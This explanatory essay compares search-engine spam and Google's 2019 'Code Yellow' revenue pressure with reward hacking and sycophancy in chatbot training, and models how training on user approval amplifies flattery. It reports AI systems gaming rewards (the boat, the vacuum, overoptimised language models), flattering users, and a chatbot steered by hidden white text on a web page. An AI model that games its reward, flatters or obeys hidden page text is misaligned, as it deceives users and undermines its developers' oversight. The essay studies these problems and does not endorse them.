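# How AI developers correct reward proxies under engagement and revenue pressure

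## What is a corrected proxy, and why compare AI labs with search engines?

A corrected proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, which its owner keeps revising as its failures come to light. Web search depends on one because nobody can directly measure how useful a page will be to the person searching. Google and its competitors score pages on things a computer can count, such as the links that point to them, and change the scoring when website owners learn to exploit it. Companies that build AI chatbots face a similar problem. They want helpful and honest models but train them on scores derived from people's ratings, and a model can learn to earn high scores in ways nobody intended.

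Search engines have kept working, more or less, through about three decades of exploitation. Perhaps AI developers can do the same by repairing their scores as faults appear. But the companies that run search engines and chatbots also want more use and more revenue, and sometimes a fault in the score increases both.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, as when a ministry that wants educated children counts exam passes. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it strongly. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In *Goodhart's Law (of AI)*, published in Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow gives the example of British ambulance services. Politicians set a maximum response time without paying for more ambulances, and the services sent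 motorbikes, which arrived on time but carried little of the equipment and could not take anyone to hospital.

Some simple algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Let V be the true value of a web page to a searcher, U its score, and D the error in the score, so that U = V + D. Anyone who selects the pages with the highest U selects for high V, but also for high D. If V and D are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of a page with score u is

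u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

If the value and the error have equal variances, half of a high score reflects value. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, a page that scores 10 has an expected value of only 1. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. The serious damage comes from people who deliberately increase the error, D, by building pages that score highly but are worth nothing. Few of these pages would exist if high scores brought no traffic. Correcting the proxy means changing the formula for the score, U, so that the errors people currently exploit get smaller.

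### From ranking scores to reward signals

The reward signal in AI training is the counterpart of a search engine's ranking score. It is a number assigned to a model's response, and training makes the kinds of response that score highly more likely. If raters prefer answers that show their working, and the reward follows the ratings, the model will show its working more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, the number usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The chatbot therefore maximises a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls the reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the preference data are already an incomplete record of what people want.

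Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. TDWI (2026), a trade publication, describes a simulated racing boat that went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Doctorow gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that was penalised for collisions detected by a sensor on its front. It began driving backwards and hitting the furniture, which the sensor did not detect.

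Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same thing in language models under controlled conditions. As they optimised a model harder against a reward model, the model's score kept rising, while its true performance rose, peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* notes that the experimenters measured "true performance" with a second, fixed reward model instead of human judges, so the result bears on real users only indirectly.

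Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests, as when a chatbot calls a user's hopeless business plan brilliant. It is a natural form of reward hacking when the reward comes from human approval, because people tend to like praise.

Once a product is in use, companies judge it by further proxies. An A/B test is a live experiment that gives different users different versions and compares how they respond. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes one at Microsoft that compared six designs of a "Find a home" box on a property site; the winner raised revenue per user by almost 10 per cent. Daily active users (DAU) is the number of people who use a product on a given day, so someone who opens a chatbot five times that day counts once. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time;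 if 400 of the 1,000 people who sign up in March are still using the product in April, one-month retention is 40 per cent. Any of these measures becomes a launch metric when a company uses it to decide whether to release a change.

### The argument from search

Several writers have already compared search engines with AI. In *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier point out that Google's software cannot read, so it judges pages by proxies such as keywords and incoming links. They predict that the industry that manipulates search rankings will move on to chatbots' answers. As an early example, they cite Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who wrote on his website, in white text on a white background, that Bing should describe him as an expert on time travel. Microsoft's chatbot soon did, though it later stopped. By late 2026, such efforts had grown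 large enough for *GEOHunter* (2026) to map a network devoted to "generative engine optimization", the AI counterpart of search spam.

In Riedl's case, an outsider games the finished system. Doctorow's comparison is closer to the training problem. He treats the decay of Google's link counts and reward hacking, where the optimisation process itself finds the gap between score and goal, as two cases of Goodhart's law. Doctorow, Donath and Schneier draw no comfort from the comparison, but the history they tell can support the hopeful argument that follows.

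1. A search ranking is a proxy for how useful a page will be.
2. Site owners have gamed that proxy since the 1990s, through the trade known as search engine optimisation (SEO).
3. Engineers at the search companies keep revising the ranking in response.
4. Search has stayed useful all the same.
5. So a gamed proxy need not end in disaster if someone keeps correcting it, and AI developers can keep correcting their reward signals.

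The first search engines matched the words of a query against the words on a page, so webmasters stuffed pages with keywords, often invisibly. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) classes this as adversarial Goodhart, because the proxy gave page creators a reason to increase word matches whether or not their pages were relevant. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, introduced PageRank, which counts links to a page and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves heavily linked. It worked because people had until then linked to pages they thought worth reading. Once links brought traffic, spammers built link farms (groups of sites that exist to link to one another) and filled the comment sections of blogs with links. Search engine optimization (SEO), which includes plenty of legitimate work as well as spam, was a $76 billion business in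 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

It is harder to tell whether the revisions work. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful evidence. It tracked 7,392 product queries of the form "best headphones" from August 2022 to September 2023, and checked the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (a privacy service that passes on Google's results) for signs of optimisation. The main sign was affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a reader buys something. Pages with these links made up 29 per cent of Google's results and 42 per cent of Bing's, compared with 2.35 per cent of a large sample of the whole web. The comparison with the whole web is a bit unfair, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews carry affiliate links. When a simple research search engine was given the same queries,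 18 per cent of its results had affiliate links, but it also found fewer reviews.

The study's findings over time matter more for the argument. Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether the search engines were losing to spam, beating it, or in a cycle where spam repeatedly enters and leaves the results as each side adjusts. They judged the last most likely. Google's "helpful content" update of August 2022 and its product reviews update of September 2022 together had the largest effect, and several spam sites disappeared entirely. Both updates fell between the team's first two data collections, so the data cannot separate their effects. After further updates in February and April 2023, the number of affiliate links per page fell by smaller amounts. Affiliate pages gradually returned between updates. The researchers call the effect of Google's changes "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived",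 but they also found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end of the year than at the beginning. The vocabulary of the pages grew steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which they read as a sign of falling quality.

One year of product reviews, a genre the team chose because it is especially vulnerable, cannot settle whether search in general has stayed useful, and little other evidence can. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) reports a lack of reliable long-run assessments of search quality. Its own comparison of Google, Bing and Apple on coding questions also uses rather narrow proxies: the number of trackers on the first result and the position of the first page from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

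Corrections can also distort the honest work they are meant to protect, a harm that spam counts don't measure. Donath and Schneier recall a rumour that Google rewarded time spent on a page, after which honest writers padded their work. They suspect this is why online recipes begin with pages of reminiscence. The search record therefore supports a fairly modest version of the fourth step: constant work by well-funded engineers has kept spam from taking over but has not eliminated it.

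### When the error pays

The company that corrects the proxy makes money from some of the proxy's errors, so it is not the neutral corrector that the argument has assumed so far.

The clearest demonstration came from a bug in an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which gave one group of users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user in that group rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Query share and revenue per search were among the main goals that Bing's executives had set, so by those goals the bug looked like a large improvement over the length of the test.

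Microsoft's analysts did not conclude that Bing should get worse. They broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session,

where a session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More queries in a session may simply mean that people are struggling. More sessions per user probably means that they were satisfied and came back, and Bing made this a key component of the criterion by which it judged experiments. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in a later textbook on such experiments, describe Bing's criterion as one that weighs revenue against measures of user experience, because revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its site with advertisements.

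So a company can correct a profitable error, and this one had a commercial reason to. Kohavi and colleagues compare bad search results to higher prices in a shop, which bring in more money at first but then drive customers to competitors. That reasoning depends on customers having a competitor to go to, managers being prepared to wait, and return visits being a sign of satisfaction. The last assumption is plausible for a search engine but much less safe for a chatbot, which people may return to because it flatters them or because they are lonely.

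### Noticing, knowing how and wanting to

A correction requires people who notice the error, know how to fix it and want to fix it. Any one of these conditions can be missing on its own, and a remedy for one gap may not help with another.

Noticing that a proxy has failed requires some source of information other than the proxy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, anyone watching only the reward score would have seen steady progress throughout the decline. Search companies have clicks, complaints and paid annotators who judge whether results are relevant, and a searcher who lands on a page of spam can usually tell. Even so, Bevendorff and colleagues warn of a gap between measured relevance and actual usefulness, and people who optimise against the measure can widen it. AI developers may not hear complaints about flattery, because some users enjoy it.

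Seeing that a proxy is failing does not mean knowing how to fix it. Google's engineers could see affiliate spam in 2022 and 2023, but it kept returning. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* argues that keeping the ranking formula secret will not hold up against a large number of intelligent adversaries, and favours proxies that are simple in concept and hard to optimise for. Such proxies are hard to find, and Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thinks the difficulty will get worse with AI. He expects people to cope for a while much as search engineers do, by recognising problems, "improving the proxies" and adding ad hoc restrictions. But he expects the task eventually to become too complex for human reasoning, so that the repairs themselves have to come from trial and error against some other easily measured target.

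Revenue and engagement pressure affect whether a company wants to correct a proxy. Wanting to correct it means that someone with authority will accept a worse number this quarter for a better product. Staff may want a correction that their managers do not. The number may be advertising revenue, as in the disputes inside Google over search, or user approval, as in OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

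The motive also affects what a company notices. Each puzzle that Kohavi and colleagues describe, including the Bing bug, took several people weeks or months to solve. Microsoft paid for that time because it thought wrong decisions would cost more. A company pleased with a surprising result has less reason to pay anyone to investigate it.

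## How did revenue targets press on Google's search-quality work?

Google's founders described the conflict between good search and advertising revenue before their company had an advertising business. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the paper that presented Google to other researchers, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would put advertisers ahead of searchers. They gave the example of a major search engine that did not return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement to appear for that search, and might have stopped paying for it if the search engine had returned the home page. Brin and Page argued that the better the results are, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want.

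Advertisers might buy influence over search results, but a search company might also lose interest in improving them even if no advertiser asks for anything. Google guarded against bought influence when it launched AdWords, its advertising system, in 2000, by letting companies pay for labelled advertisements but not for places in the unpaid results. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) describes a firewall that lets search engineers work without influence from the team that maximises advertising revenue.

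Ben Gomes, who ran Google Search from 2018 to 2020, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the company did not generally try to keep search separate from advertising (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He held to a narrower rule that an advertiser's spending could not affect its ranking. The search and advertising teams worked on the same results page and set some goals jointly. In 2019, those goals put revenue pressure on the search team.

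### The Code Yellow

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* cites testimony that Google's search advertising team consistently met a target of roughly 20 per cent annual revenue growth between 2010 and 2018. Search advertising revenue is the number of queries multiplied by the revenue per query, so if queries grow by 10 per cent, 20 per cent revenue growth requires about 9 per cent more revenue per query. If queries grow by only 5 per cent, it requires about 14 per cent more. By 2018 Google was relying increasingly on revenue per query to make up for slower query growth. Some staff thought this could not last. The Department's list of trial exhibits includes a Google document from November 2018 with the words "Fragile Strategy" in its title.

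On 1 February 2019, finance staff asked the search team to raise its target for daily active users on desktop computers by about two million in the United States and one million in Germany. The increase would align the search team's goal with the assumptions behind the sales teams' quotas, though it was very small compared with the headline target of 1.85 billion. The subsequent emails collected in Gomes (2019) show search managers working out what they could honestly promise.

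Shashi Thakur, who led a large part of search engineering, refused to commit to the new number. He wrote that the advertising team could adjust a model to deliver a given revenue per thousand queries, but he had no similar way to control daily active users (DAU). His team tried to improve search, aimed at measures that correlate with DAU, and watched DAU to track progress. The next day he wrote that they could not finely optimise DAU "unless we hack engagement". They also could not finely optimise queries without giving up their work on efficient "journeys", Google's word for what a person does to complete a task such as choosing a tent.

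Thakur compared search to a shopping mall in which each shop stands for a journey, each product examined for a query, and each purchase for a click on an advertisement. He wanted people to return to the mall often but finish quickly in each shop, which might mean that they examined fewer products per visit. He expected both aims to be beneficial in the long term. He thought the advertising team was much better at optimising for the short term.

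Nick Fox, the head of product for search, had worked in advertising and was more sympathetic to the request. He compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The advertising team worked hard on price and felt that the search team was doing too little to raise quantity. Fox thought small adjustments might raise daily active users after all. But he also believed the search team's approach was right, and said the advertising approach had produced two and a half screens of ads on mobile searches, along with strong revenue growth.

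On 5 February Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, and a colleague declared a "Code Yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention. They warned that Google would probably end the quarter well short of its revenue forecast (Fisher and Dischler, 2019). They listed weak query growth as the first cause, followed by late launches of new advertising features and weak spending by some advertisers. They asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's web browser, each to appoint someone to analyse the shortfall in queries. The Code Yellow would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the year's revenue launches were on track. Dischler asked the recipients not to spread the message, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

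The shortfall in queries may have had causes other than worse search results. Darin Fisher, an engineering leader on Chrome, suspected that people were buying Windows 10 computers and using Microsoft's Edge browser. In later emails, the head of Chrome attributed part of the shortfall to the forecast. Google was therefore asking its search staff to help make up a shortfall that better search might not have fixed.

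Google's company-wide goals for 2019 were also due to include a 2 per cent increase in commercial queries, which are searches by people who want to buy something. Thakur tried to move the growth target to 2021, because more efficient user journeys could reduce queries at first. Another colleague, Ellen West, then had the query growth figure removed because she feared it would leak and raise investors' expectations, a concern unrelated to search quality. Thakur still expected an internal goal that included query growth, and Fox reported that Dischler was unhappy with the change.

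On 6 February Gomes wrote to Fox, copying Thakur, that he tended to agree they were "getting too close to the money". He was willing to have his staff investigate lost queries but not help with lost revenue, and he worried that growth had become all they were thinking about. He added that he could be persuaded either way. In an email three months earlier, however, Gomes (2018) had called growth the right aim, provided that they first translated it into a benefit for users and avoided such things as excessive notifications.

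### Why more queries can mean worse search

The Code Yellow ended in its seventh week, after the advertising team had met both conditions. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that his own engineers had rescued the quarter's revenue by earning more per thousand queries, but that queries remained weak and the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". On 23 March Gomes drafted a reply and showed it to Fox and Thakur. He wrote that Google could easily increase queries in the short term in ways that were bad for users.

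His main example was turning off spelling correction. Suppose 1,000 people each search for something and 100 of them misspell it. With correction, Google receives 1,000 queries. Without it, perhaps 80 of the 100 notice the mistake and search again, while 20 give up. Google then receives 1,080 queries, 8 per cent more, but has served all 100 who misspelled a word worse. Bing's broken experiment had raised queries in the same way. Near Media's *Is Google’s engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* quotes two further examples from the draft: turning off ranking improvements, and placing "refinements", or suggested follow-up searches, all over the page.

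Gomes wrote that queries would have a "subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if Google decided not to do bad things to raise the query count, such as turning off spelling correction. Nobody at the company was proposing to do that.

Revenue targets likely affected search quality by influencing which changes managers chose to release. A team might test 100 changes in a year, all honest attempts to improve search. Some reduce queries because people find what they want sooner, and others increase them because people think of more things to look up. If managers favour changes that increase queries, they will release those promptly and ask for more work on the rest. Engineers will notice which projects succeed and propose more of that kind. The product then becomes worse than it would otherwise have been, though no individual decision looks like sabotage.

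Later that spring, the advertising team wanted Chrome to reverse a change to its address bar, according to the emails collected in Dischler (2019). The Chrome team had made the change about seven months earlier, and it had reduced the number of Google searches, as the team had expected. Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, replied that everyone agreed a reversal would be worse for users. When Chrome had tried it on some of them, they had noticed and called it a bug on Reddit. Fox accepted that the existing design was better, but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome, and thought the revenue at stake was large.

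Sabharwal offered other changes that would raise queries, including better suggestions as people typed. On 3 May Dischler asked again about a reversal. He warned that without more queries the sales team would miss its quota for the second quarter in a row and investors would punish Google. The emails end without a decision.

But Sabharwal had already conceded that if his team had known about the revenue problem, it probably would not have released the address-bar changes until it could balance them with others that raised queries. This concession matters more than the reversal, because it means an improvement for users has to wait if it reduces the number of queries. Sabharwal accepted this rule even while defending his users, which closely fits Gomes's prediction.

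### From queries to needs

Google eventually replaced the query count with a measure that the search and advertising teams could both accept. Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the teams wanted a measure that captured growth but was always positive for users. They chose "semantic user needs", which groups queries with similar meanings made during one visit and counts each group once.

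The government's lawyer worked through an example with him. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but expressed one need. Someone who starts with "Halloween costume" and finds one has expressed the same need with one query. If that person then searches for "D.C. restaurant", the system counts a second query and, if it works as intended, a second need. The last three rows of this table extend the example to cases the lawyer did not raise.

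| What the person does | Queries | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searches "Halloween costume" and finds one | 1 | 1 |
| Searches "costume", then "Halloween costume" | 2 | 1 |
| Searches "Halloween costume", then "D.C. restaurant" | 2 | 2 |
| Misspells "Halloween costume", gets poor results and retypes it | 2 | 1 |
| Searches "Halloween costume", finds nothing useful and gives up | 1 | 1 |
| Finds a costume, then idly clicks on a suggested search for pumpkin recipes | 2 | 2 |

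The new measure counts needs rather than queries, so it doesn't reward making people repeat themselves. Turning off spelling correction would no longer look like growth, because a misspelled query and its correction count as one need. A feature that settles a task in one query instead of three doesn't lower the team's count. If people are pleased and come back with other tasks, the number of needs should rise even while the number of queries falls.

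The measure counts the needs people bring to Google, whether or not Google meets them. A person who gives up on finding a costume adds as much to the count as one who finds it at once. The hope is that disappointed people will bring fewer needs to Google later, but this may take months to show and may not happen at all if they have no other search engine in mind. When the lawyer described the measure as a proxy for the experience of searching, Gomes said it was not quite that, but a measure of how useful Google was for a variety of needs. Google also had human raters judge the results.

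Counting needs can identify prompts that merely restate the original search, but not prompts that lead people to a new subject, such as pumpkin recipes. Those prompts raise the number of needs whether they help people or merely distract them. Near Media argues that Google has filled valuable space on its results pages with prompts such as "People Also Search" because it is desperate for more queries. Readers cannot determine Google's motive from the prompts alone, since useful and distracting suggestions look much the same on the page.

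The measure also depends on how software groups queries. A patient with an unexplained rash might search for "eczema", "psoriasis" and "ringworm". Software that groups words by topic might count these searches as one need, while software that treats each disease as a separate subject would count three, and the measure would grow because the patient was confused.

Google may also have given up less revenue than the change suggests. At the trial, the lawyer suggested to Gomes that needs involving only one or two queries accounted for 78 per cent of Google's revenue. Gomes did not know the figure or remember the presentation the lawyer showed him. If the figure is right, most of the revenue came from searches that people completed quickly, and Google could stop counting repeated queries without giving up its main source of income. That would help explain why the advertising team agreed.

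### Google's defence

Gomes told the court that he did not believe he had sent the March draft to Raghavan. He had written it in annoyance, and said he would never consider turning off spelling correction. He had sent the February email, but he attributed it to frustration with one joint goal and testified that the advertising team also wanted to keep users over the long term.

Gomes still worked at Google when he gave this evidence, more than four years after the dispute, and he had reason to play the dispute down. But the draft supports him on the main point, because in it he mentioned the harmful changes as an argument against the metric and added that "the easy ways are almost all bad". The emails contain no sign that Google made any of those changes.

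In *Requiem for Raghavan*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron suggests that Google responded to the shortage of queries by undoing earlier changes that had suppressed spam. He acknowledges that Google denies this and that it is unclear what the company did. He cites Dischler's emails about rollbacks, but the rollback in the May thread concerned Chrome's address bar, not the treatment of spam. The emails are good evidence that executives considered raising queries through a change they knew to be worse for users, but they do little to show that Google let spam back into its results.

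Raghavan gave the general defence of Google's practice five days before Gomes testified. According to the *Transcript of Bench Trial* for 26 October 2023, he said that advertising had no influence on the unpaid results. About 80 per cent of queries showed no advertisements at the top of the page, about 18 per cent showed between one and three, and fewer than 2 per cent showed four, the maximum. He also described the formula that Google uses to choose them. In simplified form it is

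long-term value = expected revenue − estimated cost to the user.

If a set of advertisements would bring in 10 cents but annoy people enough to cost Google an estimated 12 cents in future business, its value is minus 2 cents and Google should not show it. Raghavan argued that users who have a bad experience leave, so looking after them is also best for the business.

He cited a 2015 paper by Google researchers led by Henning Hohnhold. They mainly measured how people who see many poor advertisements learn to click on fewer of them, which is a slightly different effect. That gives Google a reason to limit poor advertisements even if nobody leaves, but much less reason to maintain the unpaid results, since weak results can make the advertisements beside them more attractive, as Bing's experiment had shown.

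Google's promise to keep advertising separate from ranking does not address the complaint in the 2019 emails. Finance and advertising staff wanted people to search more, and no advertiser had asked for a better position. A search team can respond to that pressure through the features it builds and the changes it releases, without selling rankings. Google could therefore keep its promise and still face the other danger in Brin and Page's airline story, that worse search results can bring in more advertising revenue.

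### What the court found about quality

The antitrust case was about whether Google had maintained its dominance unlawfully, so the court did not need to decide whether search had got worse after 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), the court held in August 2024 that Google had used exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to unlawfully monopolise the markets for general search and for the text advertisements that accompany it.

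In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024), Judge Amit Mehta called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine and credited its engineers and steady innovation. Google handled nearly 90 per cent of American search queries by 2020, compared with about 6 per cent for Bing.

The opinion also describes a 2020 Google study of what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, which indicated that Google would not lose search revenue. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company in a competitive market could not let its product deteriorate without fear of losing customers. The study and the ruling undermine the argument that Google's own interest would always stop it from degrading its ordinary results, though neither establishes that Google did so. Microsoft cared about bad results at Bing partly because it feared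 driving people to a competitor, and Raghavan's defence rests on the same fear. If searchers stay anyway, the estimated cost to the user in a formula like Google's gets smaller, and a purely commercial calculation will allow worse results.

The court did find a decline in quality for advertisers. According to the court's opinion, quoted on a slide in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of having their keywords matched to related searches. The court also found that Google had charged more for text ads than a competitive market would allow. Even advertisers, who are Google's paying customers, could not prevent these changes. In a 2016 email quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's closing slides, Dischler wrote that Google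 had "never really had market pressure to clean up advertising".

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies (2025), Mehta prohibited exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but did not make it sell Chrome. He also thought that companies building AI chatbots were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. If these measures and new competitors give users alternatives, Google will have a stronger commercial reason to correct errors that would otherwise be profitable.

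### Pressure on the people making the correction

Gomes and his colleagues corrected the proxy while under pressure to increase it, but the pressure still affected their work. In February, Fox had wondered whether requests about revenue were now simply part of their jobs, since search brought in most of the company's income. In his March draft, Gomes complained that most new staff, apart from those working on Google's voice assistant, had gone to growth projects, and that he worried about neglecting research. At the trial he called this an overstatement and said that many of the ranking teams were still pursuing uncertain ideas. He had been trying to persuade Raghavan that the search team was already doing a great deal for growth, which suggests that revenue was one of the team's concerns.

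Raghavan, who had asked for drastic steps, took over from Gomes as head of search in 2020. This put him in charge of the people who would have to take those steps, but the appointment alone doesn't show why Google made the change.

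## How does training on user approval produce flattery?

At Google, pressure for more queries could affect search through managers' decisions about which changes to release. Chatbot training automates much of that selection. Software scores many responses and adjusts the model to produce more like the ones that scored well. If users' ratings favour flattery and carry enough weight in the score, the chatbot will flatter people more without anyone at the company choosing that.

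### The training loop

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training. The company scores each response on several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in its flattering April 2025 update. Some makers of companion apps have built rewards from engagement.

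With two signals, the simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating,

where w is the weight on user ratings. A model that maximised this sum without restraint might drift into strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the starting model, meaning the one that entered this stage. Training then maximises

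average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if they have not moved at all.

This problem has a standard solution, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues derive in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

trained probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each response by the total over all possible responses gives the probabilities. β sets how strongly training pulls the model back to the starting model. If β is large, reward / β is close to zero for every response and the model barely changes, but if β is small, even a slight advantage in reward makes a response much more common. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula is a good guide to which way a model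 will change.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people show a chatbot their business plans and it responds with either flattery or candour. The starting model flatters 20 per cent of the time, so the odds of flattery are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Flattery scores 0.6 lower than candour on the main reward and 0.8 higher on user ratings, and β is 0.2.

With only two kinds of response, the formula becomes

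trained odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β),

where the reward gap is flattery's combined reward minus candour's. If user ratings get half the weight, the gap is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. Since exp(0.1 / 0.2) is about 1.65, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.41, and flattery rises from 20 to 29 per cent of responses. The last column of the table adds a penalty, which subtracts 0.2 from the reward of every flattering response.

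| Weight on user ratings (w) | Reward gap before any penalty | Flattery after training | Flattery with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.18 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.7 | +0.38 | 63% | 38% |
| 1 | +0.80 | 93% | 83% |

The gap is zero when 0.8w = 0.6(1 − w), which gives w = 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. Below this weight, training makes the model less flattering, even though users reward flattery. Above it, flattery grows quickly. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase flattery from 9 to 63 per cent, even with both signals unchanged.

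The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model explains why flattery stops at 63 per cent when w is 0.7. Flattering everyone would raise the average reward by 0.30 but incur a penalty of 0.32. At 63 per cent, the gain is 0.16 and the penalty is only 0.09. Changing β alters how far the model moves, but not the direction. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise flattery to 40 per cent at w = 0.5 but reduce it to 4 per cent at w = 0.3.

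A penalty for flattery raises the threshold to (0.6 + penalty) / 1.4. A penalty of 0.2 raises it from 0.43 to 0.57. With a penalty of 0.8, flattery would not rise above its starting level even if user ratings were the only reward.

### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this threshold. On prompts from users who believe something false, when training changes the model only slightly (a large β), sycophancy rises if responses that agree with the user earn a higher reward on average than responses that correct the mistake.

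Training shifts the balance between agreement and correction according to each one's average of exp(reward / β). When training pushes harder, which means a smaller β, a few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose 20 per cent of responses agree with the user before training and the rest correct the user. Every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.2 and one in ten scores +0.6, so agreement scores worse on average. With β = 1, agreement would fall to 19 per cent of responses, but with β = 0.2 it would rise to 37 per cent, because the few high-scoring agreeing responses would become much more common. A developer who checked only the average scores would miss this risk.

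The tilt towards agreement comes from the ratings. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring flattery = 1 / (1 + exp(−reward gap)).

A reward model would learn the worked example's user-rating gap of 0.8 if users chose flattery over candour 69 per cent of the time. If they chose it only 53 per cent of the time, the gap would be 0.12. With that smaller gap as the only reward, flattery would rise from 20 to 31 per cent with β at 0.2, and to 73 per cent with β at 0.05. A slight preference for flattery among users can therefore produce a model that flatters most of the time.

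Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models for this tilt toward agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

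They also tested whether this tilt in the reward predicts a model's behaviour. They had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. So reward models of this kind push towards honest correction on most prompts, at least for questions with a definite answer. Raters can catch a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, more easily than flattery about a business plan or a quarrel.

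Their proposed fix is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, set just high enough that training does not increase it. In the notation used here, the smallest sufficient penalty is

β × ln(average exp(reward / β) for agreement / average exp(reward / β) for correction),

or zero if that is negative. With only two kinds of response, it equals the reward gap. In the business-plan example with w = 0.7, a penalty of 0.38 would hold flattery at 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Developers would therefore lose as little as possible of whatever else the reward had taught. They did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement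 from the reward.

The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and someone who knows when the user is wrong. The detector is also a proxy, and training will exploit its mistakes. Suppose half of the flattery in the worked example is blatant ("this is brilliant") and half is subtle, such as leaving out the plan's main flaw. If the detector catches only the blatant half, then with w = 0.7, a penalty of 0.38 reduces total flattery from 63 to 49 per cent. Blatant flattery falls from 31 to 6 per cent, but subtle flattery rises from 31 to 43 per cent. A developer who measures flattery with the same detector would see only the fall in blatant flattery, and would overestimate how well the penalty worked.

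### What users reward

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides the best evidence that users reward flattery. The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

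The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

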